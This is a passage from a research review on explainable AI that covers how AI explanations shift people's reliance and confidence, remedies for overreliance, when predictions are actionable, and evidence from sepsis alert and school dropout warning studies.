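Explanations can also change doctors' confidence, as they did with the students who solved puzzles. An earlier study with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), used an AI that looked for recognised signs of melanoma and diagnosed the disease if it found at least two. The clinicians diagnosed images first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and the signs it had found, marked on the image. Adding these explanations to the AI's diagnosis raised the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system. A later study that tracked eye movements, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that explanations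 improved accuracy too.

Extra confidence is useful only when the answer is right, but in Khanna and colleagues' experiment it often went with wrong answers. They measured confidence by how much students concentrated their points on one drug, with a score of 1 meaning that one drug got all the points. Explanations raised this score from 0.89 to 0.92 when the AI was right, and from 0.84 to 0.89 when it was wrong.

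Xu and colleagues found that physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but tracked it better with written explanations (0.49). This may matter more than a few points of accuracy on the first guess, because a doctor whose confidence tracks accuracy knows when to ask a colleague. Lay people showed no such benefit, and when the AI was wrong, written explanations made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

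### From written cases to patients

All of these experiments used vignettes, meaning short written cases or single images with a known answer. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment couldn't touch a rash or ask how long it had been there, which helps explain why they got so few cases right. A doctor with a patient can take a history, order a blood test or wait a day, and any of these may reveal that the AI was wrong. But a doctor on a night shift has less time than a volunteer with 15 cases and a bonus for accuracy. Khanna and colleagues expect practising doctors to rely on AI even more than the students in their experiment did, so they consider their estimates conservative. This is a guess, and it could be wrong because practising doctors can gather more information.

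The AI systems in these experiments also made many mistakes, partly because researchers need mistakes to study. Newer models make fewer on exam questions. Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5, without any sources, answered 92.7% of a large set of dermatology questions correctly. If Khanna and colleagues' two effects applied unchanged to a model that accurate, explanations would add about 5.5 points on average. But doctors who see an error in only one of 14 cases may stop looking for errors, much as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on each application when their AI was better. Exam questions may also overstate the model's accuracy. GPT-5 was right 77.1% of the time when it had to name the diagnosis in recently published case reports without options to choose from.

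The direction of the main effect is more likely to carry over to hospitals than its size. Students, lay people and physicians in different countries all tended to move towards an answer that came with a convincing reason, and nothing about a hospital would obviously prevent this. How many patients this tendency would help or harm depends on how often the AI is wrong in hospitals, how often doctors disagree with it, and how many errors later tests would catch.

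*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment closer to practice, set in a simulated intensive care unit. Physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the data for six patients with sepsis, and told a nurse, played by a researcher, how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. The simulation adds the distractions of a ward and a person waiting for the decision, but it can't show whether patients recover. To find that out, a hospital would have to switch explanations on and off at random in its daily work, while keeping the AI's advice the same, and follow the patients. LungIMPACT used this kind of design to test reordering the X-ray queue.

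## Why explanations mislead, and which designs help

In the medical experiments, convincing explanations moved people towards wrong answers as well as right ones. Part of the reason is that many people hardly read the explanation. Those who do may find it more persuasive than it deserves, or take it as a sign that they can leave the decision to the AI. Others avoid explanations because they suspect they won't like what they find.

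### Who reads the explanation

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of presenting explanations and found that participants often skipped them. Each of the 283 online participants judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, both before and after seeing the AI's prediction. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. Some participants got no explanation, while others got one showing which facts had counted most, as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text.

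The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who got this test failed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. However, the hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally took about half as long to give their second answer when the AI agreed with their first. Quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones, perhaps because people answer easy cases quickly.

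When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time: 48% when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations had very different effects on people with and without experience of AI:

| Switched to the AI's answer after a text explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

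People without experience followed the text almost regardless of whether the AI was right. This comparison is exploratory and relies on self-reported experience. Spillner and colleagues also write that text made people 6.5 times as likely to switch, but that figure is a very imprecise odds ratio. That ratio would raise a 36% chance of switching to about 79%, roughly double.

An explanation may save no work even for people who want to check the AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which people could either do the task themselves or examine the AI's summary and explanation. The two options were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer.

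An explanation can also distract people from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people planning nurses' shifts. When the AI explained its advice, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident.

### Reasons that persuade either way

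A neutrally worded explanation can be enough to make people follow an AI more. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 online participants predicted people's incomes or whether pupils would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o predictions that were right about 67–76% of the time. One group saw only these predictions, and the others also saw reasons written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral style made people follow the AI significantly more than the prediction alone did, although the researchers had expected the effect to grow as the style became more persuasive. Participants' accuracy was about the same in all groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

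A ban on pushy language would therefore do little to prevent overreliance. Developers can also tailor an explanation to its reader. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which personalised messages were more persuasive than general ones, and one in which they were not. Tailoring a system's reasons to each loan officer might make those reasons easier to understand or only harder to resist, and measuring how often officers accept the system's advice wouldn't show which.

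*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 participants screened 48 proposals for improving access to healthcare. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations on which proposals to reject, or with those recommendations and written reasons for them.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, giving reasons for the AI's recommendations made no significant difference to how often screeners followed them. On subjective criteria, which require judgement, screeners followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. Experts were swayed as much as others.

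The researchers then compared the screeners' choices with those of an independent expert panel. An abstract that the research group TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026 reports that bare recommendations improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more proposals that the panel would have kept. An earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that both kinds of advice beat screening without AI. In both versions, reasons made people more compliant without making their decisions better than bare advice did. It is less certain that reasons cancelled out the benefit of the advice, because only the later version reports this. The panel's view is also an opinion, since nobody knows how the rejected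 projects would have turned out.

### Whose decision it feels like

People may also check less carefully if they feel the AI is responsible for the result. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested this with 200 online participants, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of them saw SHAP explanations of the AI's advice. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

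Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Those who held it more responsible tended to change more right answers to wrong ones (a correlation of 0.32). Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause overreliance by shifting responsibility to the AI.

Only the first step of this argument rests on random assignment. Participants answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so following the AI often may have led them to hold it responsible. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with giving up right answers (0.105) and with felt responsibility (0.100). With 200 people, correlations below about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Shifted responsibility is a plausible cause of overreliance, but this experiment gives little evidence that explanations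 cause that shift.

People can also follow an AI while feeling that the decision is their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of causes and effects, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, the agent argued honestly for one of two defensible options, selected by coin toss. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Yet more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

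When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who repeated its arguments may have been persuaded or may have just gone along with the agent. Either way, a manager reading their justifications would have had little idea how much the AI had influenced them.

### Avoiding what an explanation might reveal

Some decision-makers prefer not to see an AI's reasons. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and awarded real $10,000 loans. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, they chose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI and the other high risk. About 80% chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to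 see an explanation when offered one.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the ratings, and less likely to look at the explanations, than participants whose pay did not depend on the loan. When the instructions drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, which suggests that they were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than skipping the explanations because they thought the rating was enough to earn the bonus.

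Avoiding the explanations mattered because they could change participants' decisions. Participants who learned that the AI had marked down women or non-White borrowers were more likely to overrule its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations when fairness isn't at stake. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the time studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they now had grounds to disregard the rating if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. Only when the researchers took them through the reasoning did it rise, by 23.7%.

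Seeing an explanation doesn't guarantee a fairer decision. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which an AI read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" rather than words such as "research". But they were no more accurate when they did so, because a prediction that relies on gender can still be right about a particular person. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result from an online study of parole decisions, which used explanations designed to address fairness. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and the explanations, so a real system might not have the same effect.

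### Testing the remedies

A good remedy makes people follow less wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Few designs have met both conditions in experiments.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Following right advice | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | Less often | Possibly less often too | Mostly online participants |
| Evidence that people can check | Less often | More often | Factory workers, students |
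| Splitting the advice into parts | More often when the parts agree | More often when the parts agree | Online participants |
| Feedback on each answer | Unclear | Unclear | Various groups, but nobody assigned feedback at random |
| A confidence figure instead of reasons | Possibly less often | Unclear | Students |

#### Making people think first

The simplest way to make people think is to hide the AI's answer until they have given their own. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others that tested this and two other designs meant to force people to think. The designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, those who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. The article also warns that people usually abandon systems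 that demand such effort in routine work. A hospital can require its doctors to use such a system, but it can't make them think hard about the answer they give before seeing the AI's.

Answering first may also make people stubborn. All of the participants analysed by Spillner and colleagues answered first, and they rejected correct advice in about half of the cases where it would have corrected them. The odds of switching fell by 18% with each doubling of the time they spent on their first answer. The longer someone has thought about a case, the more attached they may become to their answer, whether or not it is right. So while answering first reduces overreliance, it may also increase underreliance. But a study by Green and Chen, cited by Spillner and colleagues, found that people and AI performed better together when people answered first.

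Having people answer alone first is not enough protection against a persuasive explanation. The physicians in the experiment with textbook passages did this, and most of them still gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

Matschak and colleagues suggest another safeguard, which they did not test: making users justify any change to their first answer. Users could respond by repeating the AI's explanation, as the specialists did with their agent's arguments. Asking users for a fact that the explanation doesn't mention might work better.

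#### Giving people something to check

Explanations work best when they point to evidence people can judge for themselves, as the factory workers could with their heatmaps and the students could with ChatGPT-5's reasons on logic questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier research in which people's ability to independently verify a claim predicted their reliance better than the explanation itself did.

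The screening of health proposals fits this pattern, since the AI's reasons swayed screeners on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. But screeners who already had doubts may have clicked more, so this is only weak evidence that reasons help people who examine them.

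Checking must also be quick. Suppose a radiologist needs three minutes to check an AI's reading and catches every mistake. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, the radiologist spends half an hour checking for each mistake caught. If it is wrong in one out of fifty, that rises to two and a half hours. The better the AI, the less time a busy radiologist can justify spending on each check, so a useful explanation has to make checking much faster than reading the image from scratch.

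An explanation must also tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes working out in advance how much an explanation could help:

1. Run a pilot in which people decide with the AI's advice but no explanation.
2. Estimate how accurate an ideal decision-maker could be using only the information in their answers and the AI's advice.
3. Estimate how accurate the same decision-maker could be with the explanation as well.
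4. Choose the explanation that adds most.

The paper applies this idea to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people and the AI already had, which fits the finding that they barely helped. In the other, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. A hospital could run the first step before paying for an explanation tool.

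#### Splitting the advice or leaving out the recommendation

An AI that uses several kinds of data could show what it concluded from each. A radiologist would then have a reason to look again if the X-ray suggested a tumour but the patient's history did not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 online participants judging used-car prices. Some saw only the AI's overall assessment, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photos and the technical specifications.

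When the two assessments agreed, people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing a disagreement made no difference to how often they followed it. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. In many real systems, agreement probably is such evidence, and relying on it would be sensible. But the experiment shows that people trust agreement without knowing whether it means anything, and that they can fail to use a warning sign. The paper proposes showing the two assessments only when they conflict, and telling users how reliable the AI is in such cases.

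Another design, often called evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and lets the user choose. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with conventional explanations among people reporting illegal online content. Evaluative AI limited the damage from some kinds of AI mistake. But when the AI had applied the rules too broadly, people called for the removal of too much content just as often with evaluative AI as with conventional explanations. People using evaluative AI were also slower when the AI was right, and gave no better reasons for their reports.

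Less directive advice can even be worse for experts. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3% of cases when the AI recommended one, but in only 42.9% when it listed options to avoid. Always following the recommendations would have led to the best treatment in less than a third of cases, so the physicians must have corrected many of them. No form of advice differed significantly from having no AI, so it is unclear how much even the recommendations helped. But the result gives hospitals no reason to assume that less directive advice protects doctors from error.

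#### Feedback and fewer explanations

Feedback should help people learn when the AI errs, as the analysis by Berger and colleagues tentatively suggested. But in the study by Marusich and colleagues, participants learned after each of their 20 answers whether it was right, and seeing the AI's reasons still made them rely more on its wrong predictions. Twenty cases may be too few to learn from, and the study had no group without feedback, so we cannot tell whether feedback reduced the problem.

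A system could also show an estimate of how likely it is to be right instead of its reasons. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a comparison of the two by Cohen and colleagues, whose experiments with students also included the logic questions. People corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its confidence and 16.2% when they read its explanation. The differences among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In earlier work by some members of Marusich's team, people made better decisions with information about a model's uncertainty than with its predictions alone. A confidence figure is quick to read, but it helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

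Finally, a system could show explanations only in some cases. Spillner and colleagues plan to let users choose when to see an explanation, but users may skip the ones they have a reason to avoid. In Chan's experiment, the loan officers with the most to gain from a biased prediction were the least willing to look at explanations. The system could instead offer explanations only when its answer differs from the user's first answer. Users would lose little, because they barely read explanations when the two answers match.

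Those disagreements are also where a persuasive explanation can do the most harm. Among the medical students choosing drugs, explanations raised the average score by about 14 points when the AI was right and the student's first answer was wrong, and lowered it by about 14 points when the student's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. By that measure, explaining disagreements improves scores overall only if the AI is right in at least slightly more than half of those in which one side is right. A hospital that records its doctors' first answers could calculate that share from its own cases once later tests have established the diagnoses.

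## When a prediction helps someone act

People can receive a correct prediction and trust it but still not know what to do next. A teacher who learns that a pupil will probably drop out, for example, may have no idea how to prevent it.

### Two definitions of "actionable"

Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, call an explanation actionable if people can use it to work out how to change the decision. They turned this definition into a seven-statement questionnaire, based partly on a tool for judging health leaflets. People rate, for instance, whether the information is clear, whether it helps them correct a misunderstanding about their situation, and whether they can find at least one feasible action and break it into steps.

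The team tested the questionnaire with 165 online participants on three kinds of explanation: descriptions of a typical case, counterfactuals, and directives, which list steps that would lead to the counterfactual. When participants picked the more actionable of two explanations, directives ranked first and typical cases last. On the questionnaire, directives scored higher than counterfactuals for breaking an action into steps, but the two did not differ significantly in whether people could find a feasible action. One participant assumed that most people already know roughly how to improve a credit score.

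These ratings measure perceived actionability, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. No participant had to carry out the recommended steps, so an explanation could score well even if its recommendation would fail. Following a recommendation could also change the model's prediction without improving the outcome. About half of the participants played a supervisor who had received a prediction that an employee would resign. Cutting the employee's overtime might change that prediction even if she still intended to leave.

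In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) define actionability more broadly, as support for practical action of any kind. They showed mock screens to nine doctors, who imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's help, and to five teachers, who imagined placing pupils in computer science courses. From the interviews they compiled a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, some take place outside it, such as calling a pharmacist, and some are changes in the user's thinking. For example, when asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor said, "I think I would trust the application more."

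Changes of mind made up 2,190 of the roughly 2,660 actions that the team counted. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) had already argued for counting them, because a private decision to stop using a system affects everything a person does afterwards. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to know how information affects readers. But it makes "actionable" weak praise, because an explanation that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis would also count.

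The catalogue is more useful as a record of what people want to know. Only five of its 12 kinds of information concern the model or how its makers built it. Participants most often mentioned outside references, such as clinical guidelines or state averages for a school subject. Doctors also wanted to see who else had accepted or rejected a recommendation, since a pain specialist's rejection means more than a trainee's. Information about how to report a problem or get help, and how soon an answer would come, led to the most action outside the system. One doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. The study can't show how often people would actually take these actions, because it relies on 14 people describing what they would do.

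An output can be actionable without an explanation. "Possible sepsis: examine this patient now" gives a nurse a clear task without explaining the prediction. An explanation can also supply a step that the output lacks. A credit score of 580 doesn't show an applicant what to do, but a note that an unpaid bill lowered it gives them something to pay or dispute. Other explanations are clear but don't help anyone act. If a pupil's risk score is high mainly because of her parents' education, her teacher can understand the score but can't change the cause.

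### What a prediction is worth to someone who wants to change the outcome

Liu, Barocas and colleagues worked out mathematically when predicting an outcome helps someone improve it, in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023). In their model, hidden states cause the outcome. For a college student, these might be whether she can afford to study without working long hours and whether she understands the maths her course assumes. The college can't see these states directly, but it can make a limited number of measurements. It can then take one action per student, such as giving financial aid or tutoring, which changes one state at a cost.

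A measurement has two kinds of value. Its prediction value is high if the college can use it to predict accurately who will stay. Its action value is the improvement that the college can expect if it uses the measurement to choose the best action for each student:

action value = expected success with the chosen actions − expected success with no action − expected cost of the actions

Suppose a student stays only if she has both enough money and enough maths. She has a 0.25 chance of lacking each, independently of the other. A student who stays is worth 1 to the college, and each action the college takes costs it 0.5. Out of 16 typical students, nine have both, three lack only money, three lack only maths, and one lacks both. If the college does nothing, seven will drop out.

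A perfect prediction identifies all seven. But if the college tutors them all, it saves only the three who lack nothing but the maths, and pays 3.5 to gain 3. Giving all seven financial aid has the same result. The best policy is to help nobody, so perfect knowledge of the outcome is worth nothing here. Less predictive facts are worth more:

| What the college learns about each student | Correct predictions | Best policy | Students saved | Cost | Action value per student |
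|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she will drop out | 16 of 16 | Help nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether she lacks money | 13 of 16 | Give aid to the four who do | 3 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| Whether she lacks only the maths | 12 of 16 | Tutor the three who do | 3 | 1.5 | 0.094 |

Ranking the measurements by action value exactly reverses their ranking by prediction value. Liu and colleagues call the last kind of measurement pivotal because it identifies the people for whom one particular action makes the difference. Their medical example is the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease. Many patients never develop it, but a doctor who sees it knows what to treat.

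The numbers depend heavily on the cost of tutoring. If tutoring someone costs less than 3/7 (about 0.43) of what a success is worth, tutoring everyone the prediction identifies is worthwhile. The prediction then has some value, though the other two measurements still do better.

#### When predicting the outcome is enough

Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any yes-or-no outcome that depends on yes-or-no states, with one exception. Predicting the outcome is the best single measurement only if one action always produces success, whatever else is wrong with the person. The argument runs roughly as follows:

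1. Suppose the college knows only who will drop out, and chooses the action that saves the most of them.
2. Unless this action saves them all, the college wastes money on those it doesn't save.
3. A measurement that picks out only those whom the action would save leads to the same successes at a lower cost.

The proof assumes that the college can measure any fact about the hidden states, including exactly who would benefit from tutoring. Real colleges have only maths tests, income forms and the like. The proof also assumes one action per student, and relaxing this can change the result. Suppose the college could offer both aid and tutoring to the same student, and each cost only 0.2. Offering both to all seven predicted dropouts would save all seven at a cost of 2.8, a net gain of 4.2. The college could gain at most 3 if it knew only who lacks money. A package that fixes every likely problem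 always works, so the exception applies and a plain prediction becomes very useful.

The most demanding assumption is that the college already knows how the states cause the outcome. Most prediction models don't provide this knowledge because they only find patterns. A pattern such as "students who miss classes drop out" doesn't show whether better attendance would keep anyone in college. If a student misses classes because she works nights, a letter about attendance won't help her.

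Explaining the prediction doesn't fill this gap by itself. A SHAP list shows which facts moved the model's output, but those facts may be symptoms or things nobody can change. An explanation that correctly identified what each student was missing would be very useful. In the example with an action cost of 0.5, it would let the college save the six students who lack only one thing, at a cost of 3. The action value would be about 0.19 per student, twice that of the best single measurement in the table.

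None of this applies to decisions that don't aim to change the outcome. A bank that wants to avoid bad loans only needs an accurate score of who will repay, even if it doesn't know how to make anyone more likely to repay. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs more than the score.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis comes close to the exception because doctors have a standard first response (blood tests, fluids and antibiotics) and delay is dangerous. A sepsis alert also points to a treatable condition, which is more useful than just a forecast that the patient will die. Hospitals have used these alerts for years, and their experience shows that results depend heavily on what happens after the alert.

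#### Two systems from the same period

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system made by a large supplier of electronic health records, missed 67% of sepsis patients in an outside check. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12% of its alerts were correct. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, but only 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to detect doctors' suspicions. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered the test may be correct, but it prompts an action already under way. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts.

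Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, TREWS, which asked doctors to confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they knew more. Doctors could also order treatment on the same page. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that staff at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and did so within three hours for 73% of all alerts. They report that users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

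At 38% precision, a doctor examines between two and three patients for each case of sepsis, compared with more than eight at 12%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because for one of them the doctors who saw the alerts judged whether the alerts were right, but the difference in workload is probably real.

TREWS also explained its alerts in a limited way, by listing the measurements the model had used and starring the most important ones. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals and found that they had little time to explore this feature. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked whether values had crossed fixed limits, as an older alert had done. They didn't think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended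 it, and they had seen how its developers had tested it.

Doctors could also check the alert against the patient. On clinicians' advice, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before it raised an alarm. The alarm came somewhat later as a result, but a doctor who went to the bedside would find evidence of a problem in the patient, which doctors needed more than an explanation of the model.

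It is less clear whether TREWS saved lives. Among 6,877 sepsis patients it flagged before they received antibiotics, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But this was not a randomized comparison. Clinicians may confirm fastest when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, which removes only part of this problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS's better results largely to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in many other ways.

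#### Randomized trials

The largest randomized test used a much simpler alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) compared screening with no screening at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The computer raised an alert when a patient showed at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first, the computer recorded alerts without showing them to staff. Wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. Each visible alert displayed a prompt for the nurse and doctor to assess the patient at the bedside, along with recommended tests and treatment.

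According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. But only 14% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 7% under silent alerts, and lactate tests rose from 10% to 14%. Some of the other patients will not have needed either.

After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). The raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and because wards switched to visible alerts over time, more of the patients under visible alerts had COVID-19. Adjusting for this is legitimate, but the evidence of a benefit depends entirely on the adjustment being right. There were also signs of harm, as patients under visible alerts had higher adjusted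 odds of an emergency resuscitation call, dialysis, and a gut infection that antibiotics can cause.

Smaller trials measured whether treatment came sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in a Thai hospital, where a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median wait fell by only four minutes. Another trial, with 598 emergency patients, combined a computer warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The message may have mattered as much as the flag, because it went to someone whose job was to get the drug to the patient, but the trial didn't test the two separately.

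*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after a hospital introduced a deep-learning alert for nurses in its emergency department, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance with the standard treatment rose by 5. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that care was improving anyway.

Pooling the trials doesn't settle whether alerts save lives. *The Effect of Sepsis Alert Systems on Mortality* combined seven randomized studies of 3,409 patients, published before the Saudi trial. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. The reviewers considered this too little evidence to recommend electronic alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies, not all of them randomized, and found a 19% lower risk of death with a much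 narrower interval. The two estimates are similar, so the disagreement is mostly about how far to trust non-randomized studies. The Saudi trial strengthens the case for alerts but doesn't make it conclusive.

Many developers never test whether their model helps patients. Only three of the 11 studies of sepsis models in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened to patients after a hospital started using the model.

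### School dropout warnings

Schools have a harder problem than hospitals, because no standard treatment exists for a pupil who is likely to drop out. She may need money, tutoring, a different timetable or help at home. Liu and colleagues expect an accurate prediction to be of little use for choosing an action in such cases.

The observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings suggested that they had little or no effect on graduation, which fits this expectation. That doesn't prove the explanation, because schools may instead have ignored the warnings, or teachers may already have known which pupils were struggling. In either case, better predictions alone would probably not have helped much.

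For *Lost in Translation* (2022), 15 education experts each discussed a machine-learning paper about education, and 12 brought up the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it. One professor complained that researchers fought over tiny gains in accuracy while "nobody had anything to do that would actually help these people". Another pointed out that if a school learns a pupil has a 97% chance of dropping out, it still has to find good teachers for her. A third worried that risk scores would become an "unfunded mandate", with teachers expected to fix whatever problems the scores revealed.

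The experts did see uses for prediction. A school that already runs an effective programme can use a more accurate model to direct it to the right pupils. Predictions for a whole college can also raise useful policy questions, such as whether its financial aid programme meets students' needs. In both cases, someone still has to test whether the help improves results.

Georgia State University's advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomized trial. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of predicting several risk factors that the university can act on, chosen with the available help in mind. An adviser who learns that a student is failing a course she needs for her degree can begin with that course. The trial tested the whole programme, including the advisers' time, so the gain can't be attributed to the predictions alone. The result still suggests that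 schools should start from the help they can offer and then look for signs of who needs it.

Adding explanations to a general risk score may not give a school the same benefit. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025), five explanation methods systematically disagreed about the same students and models. Expert educators found the explanations very useful for deciding what to do, but disagreed about which ones to trust. The school's choice of software might therefore determine whether a teacher arranges tutoring or a talk about attendance. An explanation can be actionable, in that it makes a step easy to find, and still waste a term by recommending the wrong help.

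### A clear next step without reasons, or reasons without a next step

A hospital would often do better with an accurate alert that specifies a response but gives no reasons than with a risk score that is explained but leaves the response open. The choice depends on how much the right response varies among the patients flagged and how much harm a wrong response would do.

The college example can show both effects. Suppose again that the college may give a student both kinds of help. It could use only the prediction and offer both to all seven predicted dropouts, or it could use a perfect explanation of what each student lacks. The table gives the total net gain for the 16 students.

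| Cost of each action | Bare prediction, everyone flagged gets both kinds of help | Perfect explanation, each student gets only what she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

A bare prediction with a standard response achieves more than three quarters of what a perfect explanation would when the response is a small burden, but nothing when the burden is large. A bedside check for sepsis is a small burden, so an alert can reasonably trigger one without giving reasons. Giving strong antibiotics to every flagged patient would be a larger one, as the extra gut infections in the Saudi trial suggest. An explained score that nobody acts on has a net gain of zero, however well people understand it and whatever the burden of responding.

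The sepsis studies are consistent with this reasoning but don't test it directly. TREWS displayed some reasons, though few people explored them. The alert in the Saudi trial was simple enough to need no separate explanation, since any nurse could check the three signs. In both cases staff could also guard against false alarms by examining the patient, and a loan officer or a teacher has no easy equivalent. A specified response can also be wrong for a particular patient, such as one whose failing heart can't cope with extra fluid. The doctor has to notice that from the patient's condition, because a more detailed explanation of the model wouldn't necessarily include it.

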